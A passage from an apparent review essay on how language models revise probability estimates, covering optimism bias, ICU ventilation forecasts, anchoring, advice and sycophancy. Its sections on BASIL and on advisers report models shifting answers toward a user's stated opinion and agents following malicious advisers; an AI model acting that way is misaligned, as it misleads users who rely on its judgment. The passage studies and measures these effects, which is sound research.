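In one scenario, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, for a Skew of −8. GPT-5.4's average Skew over all the scenarios was +10.0.

Of 16 models from eight providers, 14 had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 to +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), which they call pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the Skew disappeared.

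This reading is flawed because the formula treats good and bad outcomes identically, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the Skew. A positive Skew means that the model overrates at least one of the outcomes, and a model that overrates whatever the question mentions will also have a positive Skew. The average answers of six models show this problem.

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
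| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimists although they rated bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities but still count it as an optimist. A tendency to answer yes or no would explain the signs at least as well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". It remains unknown whether any of the 16 models favours good outcomes, because testing this would require scenarios with known probabilities.

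Alignment training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, changes the Skew, but not in a consistent direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 raw models with their assistant versions. The Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. Although about 40% of the raw model's answers were unusable in the two largest Llama pairs, the evidence is still fairly good that training affects how a model rates the outcome it is asked about, and that the effect differs between developers.

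Whatever the source of the tilt, it need not affect revision. Suppose a model adds a constant c to the correct log-odds every time it answers a question. Before the evidence it reports L₀ + c, and afterwards L₁ + c. The difference is

(L₁ + c) − (L₀ + c) = L₁ − L₀,

which is the correct weight of evidence. A Skew of +10 corresponds to a c of about 0.2 when both outcomes are equally likely. If the correct revision is from 0.20 to 0.50, such a model goes from 0.234 to 0.550. Both its answers are too high, but the change in log-odds is 1.39, exactly as it should be. In percentage points, the movement is 31.6 instead of 30, because the tilt has changed the headroom.

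If a model's error only adds a constant to the correct log-odds, its revisions are unaffected, because the constant cancels when the earlier log-odds are subtracted from the later ones. If the model also multiplies the correct log-odds by some factor, every revision grows or shrinks by that factor. A bias that appears only after good news distorts some revisions and not others. Measuring the level of the stated probabilities can't detect either of these last two problems.

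Cho and Koshiyama ran two tests that do involve changing evidence. In one, they wrote series of four descriptions in which the evidence for or against an outcome grew steadily stronger, and checked whether the model's probability moved steadily with it. In English, each of the five models tested moved the wrong way on 28% to 33% of the steps. The rate was about the same for the "pessimistic" Claude models as for Mistral Large, which had a Skew of +12.2, so the overall tilt of a model's probabilities did not predict how often it moved the wrong way. These rates are well above the 5% to 9% that Jhang found in the best models, perhaps because neighbouring descriptions differ only slightly, so random variation can easily reverse the order of their probabilities.

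The other test added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, for example that a start-up had kept several customers or that its expenses were rising. Estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the two models' overall estimates lean in opposite directions. Encouraging sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, while discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The models may favor good news, or the encouraging sentences may have been stronger evidence. Separating these explanations requires good and bad news of comparable strength. The same problem arises with patients whose test results get worse or better.

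## Worsening and improving signs in intensive care

Hospital records allow researchers to follow one patient as the measurements get worse or better. For *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) selected 1,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital stays. These patients all went on to need invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. Zeng and Zhang matched each one with a patient of the same sex and similar age, in the same unit, who did not need it. They summarised each patient's condition at up to four times (6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission), always before any ventilation began. For each of the 6,580 summaries, a model stated the probability that the patient would need invasive ventilation within the next 24 hours.

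Only one of the experiments compared several models. All the others used Qwen3-8B, with random sampling and written reasoning switched off.

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Estimates with and without the model's previous assessment | Eight, with 4 to 32 billion parameters |
| The same comparison for patients who may need drugs to raise their blood pressure | Qwen3-8B |
| Controlled changes to breathing measurements | Qwen3-8B |
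| Invented earlier estimates from 10% to 90% | Qwen3-8B |
| Two corrective prompts | Qwen3-8B |
| Checking revisions against measured changes | Qwen3-8B |

Qwen3-8B forecast ventilation badly. Its AUROC was 0.545, where guessing gives 0.50, and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.50. Its probabilities can't be used to estimate a patient's real risk, but an experiment can still measure how they change when one part of the input changes.

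### Controlled changes to breathing

For each transition between consecutive summaries, Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier measurements and the model's earlier assessment and invented the new breathing measurements. In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplementary oxygen. The improving versions changed the same measurements in the opposite direction. The changes came in three strengths, and Zeng and Zhang gave the model every version of 4,545 transitions.

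| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation (points) | Oxygen flow (litres per minute) | Average rise after worsening (points) | Average fall after improving (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The estimate rose in at least 97% of the worsening cases and fell in 87% to 92% of the improving ones. Stronger changes almost always moved the estimate at least as far as weaker ones.

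Two controls tested whether any new text would have had this effect. A neutral message, which said that no new breathing measurements were available, left the average estimate unchanged. A redundant message, which repeated the old measurements, moved the estimate by 0.7 points on average and didn't change it in 97% of cases. Sampling was off, so random variation between calls can't explain the movements either. The model was responding to the measurements, and its estimate moved further when they got worse, by 4.8, 12.1 and 19.7 points at the three strengths.

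Whether worsening or improving signs had the stronger effect depends on the starting estimate as well as the change in percentage points. For example, suppose worsening signs would raise a patient's estimate by 45 points and improving signs would lower it by 26. From 0.30, the estimate would rise to 0.75 or fall to 0.04, changes of 1.95 and 2.33 in log-odds, so the improving signs have the stronger effect. From 0.45, it would rise to 0.90 or fall to 0.19, changes of 2.40 and 1.25, so the worsening signs have nearly twice the effect.

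### What the headroom correction corrects

To allow for headroom, Zeng and Zhang divided each rise by the room above the earlier estimate and each fall by the room below it, and subtracted the second share from the first:

asymmetry = rise / (100 − earlier estimate) − fall / earlier estimate.

A positive value means that worsening signs used more of the available headroom. The average was −0.030 for subtle changes, 0.061 for moderate ones and 0.158 for strong ones. With strong changes, worsening signs used the larger share in 67% of transitions and improving signs in 27%. Zeng and Zhang conclude that headroom accounts for the raw difference when the evidence is weak but not when it is moderate or strong.

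The conclusion holds only if an unbiased reviewer would score zero. Zeng and Zhang did not test this, and it was already untrue of the code check with a prior of 0.20. Bayes' rule gives the answer for other starting points. Let p be the earlier probability, and suppose that the worsening signs have a likelihood ratio of L and the improving signs a ratio of 1/L, so that they are equally strong. A perfect Bayesian then uses these shares of the available room:

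upward share = p(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1))

downward share = (1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 + (1 − p)(L − 1)).

The two are equal only when p is 0.50. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the results are:

| Earlier probability | Upward share | Downward share | Asymmetry of a perfect Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.231 | 0.730 | −0.499 |
| 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.706 | −0.331 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.706 | 0.375 | +0.331 |
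| 0.90 | 0.730 | 0.231 | +0.499 |

Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for most patients. The average of 0.158 can't be judged without knowing how the earlier estimates were distributed, because the correct average would be negative if most of them were low and positive if most were high. For the same reason, the small negative value for subtle changes is not evidence that the model preferred reassuring signs.

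The breakdown by earlier risk is more informative. Zeng and Zhang sorted the transitions into four groups, from the lowest earlier estimates to the highest, and found asymmetries of 0.324, 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067 after strong changes. They argue that the four positive values count against a simple floor or ceiling effect. But if the evidence were equally strong in both directions, Bayesian updating would produce values well below zero in the lowest group, rising to well above zero in the highest. The model's value in the lowest group is therefore more than 0.324 above the Bayesian one, which means it gave too much weight to worsening signs. If its estimates in the highest group were around 0.80, the Bayesian value there would be about 0.33, and the observed 0.067 would mean that the model gave relatively more weight to improving signs.

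A model that underweights its earlier estimate would produce part of this pattern even without a bias towards alarm. Suppose it halves the earlier log-odds before adding the evidence. From 0.20, equally strong signs with a ratio of 4 would take it up to 0.67 or down to 0.11. The asymmetry would be +0.14, compared with −0.33 for a Bayesian. From 0.80, the same halving would give −0.14. All four observed values are positive, so underweighting can't be the whole explanation, and the worsening signs must also have had more effect overall.

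That extra effect may have been justified, because a worsening sign and an improving sign of the same size can differ greatly in strength as evidence, as can the two results of a code check whose error rates differ. Suppose that saturation drops by 7 points in 30% of patients who will need a ventilator and 3% of those who won't, and rises by 7 points in 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. The drop has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the rise has a ratio of one half, so a reviewer who moved equally far in log-odds after both would be mistaken.

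The invented worsening and improving changes probably differed in physical size, because Zeng and Zhang kept all values within physiological bounds, which restrict improvement more than deterioration. Saturation can fall 7 points from 97%, but it can rise only 3. A patient who receives no supplementary oxygen can't receive less. Slower breathing is reassuring only up to a point, since a drop of 14 from 18 breaths a minute would leave 4, which is an emergency.

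Researchers could settle this with the database, which records what happened to the patients. They could find real cases in which saturation and breathing rate changed by these amounts, count how many of those patients needed a ventilator, and derive a likelihood ratio for each direction. They could then compare the model's changes in log-odds with those ratios. The results so far show that Qwen3-8B changes its estimate more after worsening signs than after improving ones, but not whether it changes it too much. They also come from a single model, and Kudum and colleagues found that code-review models differ in which way they lean after warnings.

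### How much an earlier estimate counts

In the second controlled experiment, the patient's measurements stayed the same and only the earlier risk estimate changed. Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B a previous assessment that was blank except for a risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and asked for a new estimate. Across 4,574 summaries, the new estimate was on average 26.2 percentage points higher when the supplied risk was 90% than when it was 10%. For patients who might need blood-pressure drugs, the difference was 24.5 points. In about 30% of the ventilation cases, however, raising the supplied risk lowered the new estimate at one or more steps.

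Zeng and Zhang also report that a misleading earlier figure increases the error. The average absolute error was 0.326 when an extreme earlier figure agreed with the outcome (90% for patients who needed a ventilator, 10% for those who didn't) and 0.588 when it contradicted the outcome. This increase of 0.262 is the same result as the 26.2-point shift, expressed as error. When a patient needs a ventilator, the error is 100% minus the estimate, so lowering the estimate raises the error by the same amount. When a patient doesn't need one, the error equals the estimate, so raising the estimate raises the error by the same amount.

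Whether 26 points is too much depends on what the supplied figure represents. If it is a real prior, based on information the model no longer has and formed before the latest evidence, Bayes' rule requires a far larger effect. Figures of 10% and 90% should then lead to answers 80 points apart if the new evidence is neutral. Those figures are 4.39 apart in log-odds. If the model's answers ran from 0.37 to 0.63, they were only 1.06 apart, so the figure had about a quarter of its proper weight. If the model can already see everything behind the figure, the figure should have no effect, because using it would count the same evidence twice.

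How much two findings together should raise a risk estimate depends on whether they are independent. Suppose 20% of similar patients need a ventilator, and either the chart or a doctor's bedside examination alone would raise a patient's risk to 0.50. If the two provide independent evidence, each multiplies the odds by 4, and together they raise the risk to 0.80. If the doctor only read the chart, the risk stays at 0.50.

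Each summary covered the preceding 24 hours, and the last one came 24 hours after admission, so every summary reached back to the start of the intensive-care stay. Qwen3-8B's own earlier assessments could therefore add a little about the order of events, but hardly any new measurements. The invented figures contained no information, but the prompt presented them as the model's previous assessment and gave no sign that they were invented. In the main comparison, the model was instructed to keep or revise that assessment, which implies that it deserves some weight.

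A better test varies the stated source of the figure. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models 50 factual questions with numerical answers and supplied a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the number to a random-number generator and another to a reliable reference source. Jhang then measured how much of the gap between the high and low numbers, on a logarithmic scale, reappeared in the answers. For numbers described as random, the share was close to zero (−0.03 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5). For numbers attributed to the reference source, it was 0.43 and 0.49, so these models used the figure when they had a reason to and otherwise ignored it.

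The result for Qwen3-8B was 0.95 with random numbers, but its 95% interval ran from −0.23 to 2.23, so it doesn't show whether this model can tell a good source from a worthless one. A model's confidence may also affect how easily it is influenced. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that an arbitrary number can still influence models with low confidence even when their answers are accurate, while confidently wrong models can resist it. A model that can barely predict which patients will need a ventilator is probably susceptible too.

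### When the model sees its own previous assessment

The comparison with eight models used the patients' real measurements. Each model assessed every summary twice, once from the summary alone and once with its own assessment of the previous summary, including the reasons it had listed for and against deterioration. For Qwen3-8B, seeing the earlier assessment raised the estimate by an average of 9.5 percentage points. It moved the estimate further from the outcome (0 or 100%) in 46% of the 4,580 later summaries and closer in 30%, and increased the average absolute error by 3.6 points. The figures were almost identical for the blood-pressure patients.

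All eight models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families, had a higher average error when given their earlier assessment, with increases of 0.4 to 3.6 points. Among the estimates whose error changed, 53% to 60% got worse. Qwen3-8B had the largest increase in error and the largest share of worse estimates, so the experiments that used only this model tested the one most affected by the earlier assessment. Larger models did better in the Qwen and Mistral families but worse in the MedGemma family.

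Absolute error overstates the damage. Unlike the Brier score, it isn't minimized by forecasting the true risk. For a patient whose true risk is 0.30, a forecast of 0.30 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of zero has an expected error of 0.30. When most outcomes are negative, raising every estimate by the same amount therefore increases the average error. Most outcomes here probably were negative, because half of the patients never needed a ventilator and those who needed one only after 48 hours counted as negative at all four times. If 31% of the later summaries were positive, adding 9.5 points to every estimate would increase the average error by 9.5 × (0.69 − 0.31), or 3.6 points, which is the entire observed increase.

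The earlier assessment clearly changed Qwen3-8B's answers, by an average of 15 points up or down, but it is much less clear that it made the already poor forecasts noticeably worse. Over all the summaries, the Brier score rose only from 0.281 to 0.284, and the AUROC fell from 0.545 to 0.541. For the blood-pressure patients, the AUROC improved slightly, from 0.574 to 0.582.

### Two prompts and a check against the measurements

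Zeng and Zhang tested two prompts telling Qwen3-8B to rely less on its earlier assessment. An "evidence-first" prompt instructed it to form an estimate from the current measurements before looking at the earlier assessment. An "anti-anchoring" prompt warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident. The prompts reduced the pull towards the earlier estimate by only 1.4 and 1.3 points respectively. The evidence-first prompt made no clear difference to accuracy. With the anti-anchoring prompt, the share of estimates that the earlier assessment made worse rose by 4 points, and the average error rose by 0.4.

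Their explanation is that a general instruction to distrust an earlier assessment doesn't specify which revisions the current measurements support. The evidence-first prompt may have failed for a simpler reason. The required output had no field for a first estimate, and written reasoning was off, so the model had nowhere to write the number it was supposed to form. In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, models weighed old evidence correctly once they wrote down the counts. The prompts may also have had the wrong target, since much of the earlier assessment's effect was to raise the estimates generally, and a weaker pull towards the previous number wouldn't remove that rise.

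The more successful remedy left the prompt unchanged and checked the model's revisions afterwards. Zeng and Zhang call it Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update, or EVLU. It compares the estimate the model makes when given the earlier assessment with the one it makes without it. EVLU then uses changes in seven measurements to judge whether the patient's breathing has worsened or improved since the previous summary. A change in saturation counts if it exceeds 2 points, for example, and a change in blood acidity if it exceeds 0.03 on the pH scale. If the earlier assessment raised the estimate, EVLU accepts the higher number only when enough measurements, on balance, indicate worsening. It likewise accepts a lower number only when enough indicate improvement. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made without the earlier assessment.

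| Net votes required | Revisions kept | Share of kept revisions that increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,503 | 60.4% |
| At least 2 | 258 | 46.9% |
| At least 3 | 77 | 41.6% |

Requiring a single vote hardly helped, with 58.4% of the kept revisions still increasing the error. Requiring two votes did better than chance. Zeng and Zhang kept 258 revisions at random, repeating this 10,000 times, and found that an average of 60.4% increased the error. That share rarely fell below 55%. Part of the gain from requiring two votes may have come from the direction of the kept revisions rather than their quality. Upward revisions usually increase the absolute error when most outcomes are negative, and the random selections did not hold the mix of upward and downward revisions constant.

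With two votes required, EVLU discarded 93% of the revisions, and its average error was still no lower than that of a model that never saw its earlier assessments. A hospital using it would have to run the model twice per summary for no gain in average accuracy. Zeng and Zhang describe it as a proof of concept that is not ready for use. Given these figures, it is better to leave the earlier assessment out of this model's prompt.

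### Good news and bad news in people

A well-known finding is that people show the opposite pattern, revising their estimates more when news is better than expected than when it is worse. In the usual experiment, participants estimate their own chance of an event such as card fraud, see how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate again. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, cite many studies that found this pattern. The effect can be small. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, which tested about 600 people, it was 0.16 standard deviations, and 47% of participants revised their estimates more after good news while 33% revised them more after bad news.

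This research has the same difficulty with benchmarks. The 27 participants in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* revised their estimates less after bad news than after good, but simulated Bayesian updates were larger after bad news, so even equal revisions would have departed from Bayes' rule. In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) challenged the evidence that people update less after bad news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* replies that Shah and colleagues' findings were inconsistent and their experiments flawed.

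Researchers have since turned to neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent. If people's estimates were lopsided for these too, the task itself would be the cause. Burton and colleagues reported such lopsidedness in 2022, but Garrett and Sharot found none in 100 new participants.

Forecasting whether a stranger will need a ventilator has little bearing on the forecaster's own prospects, so the closest human comparison is how people respond to news about others. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, asked more than 1,500 people about matters such as infant mortality and survival from childhood leukaemia. Each participant gave a median guess, one they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that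 was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it.

In this design, both messages were equally likely from either source, so good and bad news were equally strong evidence and a Bayesian would give each a 50% chance of being true. Participants gave good news 57.5% and bad news 57.8%, trusting both slightly too much and showing no preference between them. But the same people rated news that suited their political party 5.3 points more believable, and news that they had outperformed others 8.5 points more believable. Thaler concludes that pleasant news alone isn't enough to distort people's judgment.

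Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, found no asymmetry for money either. Participants knew the prior probability of each of two states and the accuracy of the signals about them, and some of them would earn a bonus in one of the states. Barron fitted an equation to their answers:

new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + γ × weight of the signal,

with one γ for good news and another for bad. Perfect Bayesian updating has all three numbers equal to 1. On average people came close to that, although individuals varied widely, and Barron notes that other experiments have found stronger responses to good news, to bad news or to neither.

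In *Conservative Updating*, Kovach (2021) describes a reluctant updater as someone whose new probability is a weighted average of the old one and the Bayesian answer. If the old probability gets more weight after bad news than after good news, the updater will show a good-news effect without overreacting to good news.

Barron's equation separates neglect of the earlier estimate, which makes δ less than 1, from an unequal response to the two kinds of news, which makes the two values of γ differ. The headroom correction does not distinguish these effects. Fitting the equation to Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities would show how much of the asymmetry comes from each, but someone would first have to measure how strongly each breathing change predicts the need for a ventilator.

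## Advice and arguments over several turns

In the intensive-care experiments, Qwen3-8B received an earlier risk estimate but had no way to tell how much information the estimate contained. Advice is easier to judge when the model knows how often the adviser is right. An adviser with 70% accuracy has a known likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule determines exactly how far the advice should move a probability.

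### Advice of stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested how language models respond to agreement and disagreement. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt introduced an invented adviser, described as another language model, and gave its accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. The adviser's answer matched the model's first choice, differed from it, or was blanked out. The second prompt also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". These variations made 36 versions of each question.

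The models were Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), GPT-4o, o1-preview and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most of the detailed results are for the smaller Gemma, which answered 2,000 questions in every version. Confidence here is the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match how often the first answers were right, and the models never stated a probability themselves.

For the Bayesian benchmark, let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the first answer is right, an adviser who disagrees must be wrong, which has probability 1 − r. If the first answer is wrong, that adviser is right, which has probability r. The odds that the first answer is correct therefore become

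after opposing advice: p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

after supporting advice: p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r).

If a model's confidence is 0.80 and its adviser is right 70% of the time, opposing advice should lower the confidence to 0.63 and supporting advice should raise it to 0.90. This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. According to the prompt, both had trained on the same data, so a careful reader might suspect shared mistakes and give agreement less weight.

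When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the benchmark, and supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is especially sensitive to contradiction. They add that simple sycophancy doesn't explain the result, because a sycophantic model would also overweight supporting advice.

The ratios compare changes in probability rather than in log-odds, which weakens both conclusions because a high probability has little room to rise. Suppose a model starts at 0.90, hears from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and counts all advice twice. Opposing advice lowers its probability to 0.36 instead of 0.69, which is 2.6 times the correct fall. Supporting advice raises it to 0.993 instead of 0.973, which is only 1.3 times the correct rise. An equal over-reaction to both kinds of advice can therefore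 produce ratios close to the reported ones. The limited room to rise may not explain the whole difference, because with an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the same double counting would give a ratio of 1.7 for supporting advice. Ratios calculated in log-odds would show how much of the difference comes from the model treating the two kinds of advice differently.

The over-reaction to disagreement itself is on firmer ground. A Bayesian should switch answers when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

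| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its answer should have no effect. Gemma gave the guess as much weight as advice from a source that is right 77% of the time. The invitation to reconsider can't be the cause, because the prompts with a blanked-out adviser also contained it, and Gemma's confidence on those prompts matched the benchmark almost perfectly. A simpler possible cause is that the appearance of an option's letter in the advice raises that letter's token probability. A prompt that mentions the letter without recommending it would test this.

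### Attachment to a visible answer

Gemma behaved very differently when it could see its first answer. The table shows how far, on average, its final confidence in that answer was above or below the benchmark.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Supporting | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | +0.086 |

The design separates the effect of advice from the effect of the model seeing its own first answer, which an ordinary conversation mixes together. With no advice, the two columns differ only in whether the model sees that answer, and seeing it raised confidence by about 21 points. With the answer hidden, only the advice can change the model's confidence. Psychologists can't run the hidden-answer version on people, because people remember what they said, but a model given a fresh prompt has no memory of its first answer.

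When Gemma sees its answer and receives opposing advice, the two effects nearly cancel, so a test of only that condition would show a model close to the Bayesian benchmark. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as the benchmark implies. Seeing the answer also reduced how often Gemma changed it after opposing advice, from 85% of cases to 39%.

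Three further experiments narrow down the cause of the attachment:

- To check for simple copying, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still reading the question.
- Models might trust text in the prompt over facts they have to recall. But the attachment was just as strong for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.
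- When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the attachment disappeared. The model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

The last result also counts against a rational explanation. If a model's answers vary randomly between calls, an earlier answer deserves some weight as a second opinion. An answer from a similar model would deserve just as much weight, yet it had no such effect.

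The Gemma models, GPT-4o and o1-preview all changed their earlier answers less when those answers were shown to them. The Gemma models and GPT-4o also over-reacted to opposing advice, but this couldn't be measured in o1-preview because its token probabilities weren't available. The DeepSeek model did not follow the advice, so it couldn't be compared. These models are old, and the attachment to earlier answers may depend on the set-up. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) found that a similar bias varied greatly with prompt wording, might be weaker in larger models, and grew when agents perceived that they were in control.

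### A user's opinion as evidence

Advice often comes from the user, whose accuracy is rarely stated. A user who writes "I believe the buyer will accept" has still provided evidence, so a model that raises its probability a little may be reasoning correctly. Sycophancy is the part of the shift that exceeds what the user's opinion justifies as evidence.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by attributing the same opinion to different people. The model estimates the probability of an outcome from some evidence with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named stranger who believes the outcome will happen, and then with the user believing it. Their measure of sycophancy is

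user effect = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the stranger's opinion.

They tested it on three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a particular country. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds. The last column shows what a probability of 0.50 would become under the user effect alone.

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect if it is the user's | 0.50 becomes |
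|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | +1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | +0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +0.26 | +0.35 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | +0.18 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 0.52 |

Every model gave more weight to advice from the user than to advice from a stranger, but for the two commercial models the difference was only about two percentage points. Without the stranger for comparison, GPT-4o-mini's whole shift of 0.40 would have looked like sycophancy, though it was five times the extra shift that came from the user being the source.

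The measure assumes that the user and the stranger are equally good judges. If the user knows more about the case than someone who is only a first name in a prompt, the user's opinion deserves some extra weight, and the measure overstates sycophancy. It may also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues suspect that quoting a single opinion hints at what the user thinks, in which case part of the response to the stranger is sycophancy too. Kumaran and colleagues stated how accurate their adviser was, and stating the same accuracy for the user and the stranger would remove most of this doubt.

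BASIL also measures the gap between a model's answer and the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. Before anyone gave an opinion, the root-mean-square gap was 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion changed it by between −0.03 and +0.06, so most of the inconsistency does not come from pleasing the user.

Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increases this error when a model has already over-reacted to the evidence and usually reduces it when the model has under-reacted. This is mostly arithmetic, since raising a probability that is already too high moves it further from the benchmark. The benchmark also excludes the user's opinion, so even a justified response to that opinion counts as an error.

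Training the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers reduced the user effect from 1.16 to 0.12. Much of this apparent improvement came from the model treating strangers more like users, as the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The trained model still moved 0.78 towards a user's opinion, compared with 1.16 before.

### Advisers with something to gain

An adviser's motives affect how much a recommendation should change a probability. If a salesperson recommends 95% of good products and 80% of bad ones, a recommendation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19 and should raise the probability that a product is good from 0.50 to 0.54. If a friend with nothing to gain recommends 60% of good products and 10% of bad ones, the ratio is 6 and the probability should rise from 0.50 to 0.86. Models already discount anonymous hearsay a little, and a sales commission is a stronger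 reason to discount a claim than anonymity is.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested whether models take motives into account. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy image, then saw a number from another player with an easier image. As they should, the models moved further towards that number when they had secretly seen the player's answer than when the player had offered it as advice, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one.

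The models' shifts were often larger than people's. When the models reasoned in writing, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying. These larger shifts may be reasonable, because the models' first guesses were right less often than people's.

A more demanding test involved recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four characters with four possible incentives. Each model rated how trustworthy the characters were, how attractive the incentives were, and how good the recommended option seemed. Wu and colleagues put the first two ratings into a rational model of a speaker who chooses words to maximise

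λ × the listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × the speaker's benefit,

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The rational model then predicts how much each recommendation should count. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4o's judgments and 0.85 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 0.7 with those of the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to it, and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

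These good results did not carry over to real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three models the same kinds of questions. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31.

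The fall in correlation probably overstates how much the models' judgment changed. Every channel had a paid sponsorship, so the incentives differed less than in the invented cases, and a correlation shrinks when its inputs vary less. Real advertisements also contain facts about the product, which a sensible listener should use but the rational model leaves out. The models judged all 16 invented speakers in one conversation, where the contrasts were obvious, but judged each video separately. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the models' discounts were large enough.

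*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that capable models acting as agents also follow malicious advisers, and attributes this to naive trust rather than an inability to evaluate the advice. The paper proposes keeping the adviser's arguments away from the model that acts. One query extracts the recommended action, another estimates the value of the outcome, and a third chooses an action without seeing the advice. The system then updates its estimate of the adviser's intentions.

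### Evidence that arrives turn by turn

In most of these experiments the model receives one piece of advice. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations with seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to the tokens for multiple-choice options, and rotated the order of the options to cancel any preference for a position.

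| Setting | Evidence | What the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 100 flips, one per turn | The next flip |
| Film ratings | 50 ratings from one of four types of viewer | The viewer's type and their rating of another film |
| Reddit disputes | A post in instalments, told neutrally, apologetically or defensively | Whether the community blames the poster |
| Medical triage | Symptoms from a patient who may exaggerate or play them down | One of four levels of urgency |

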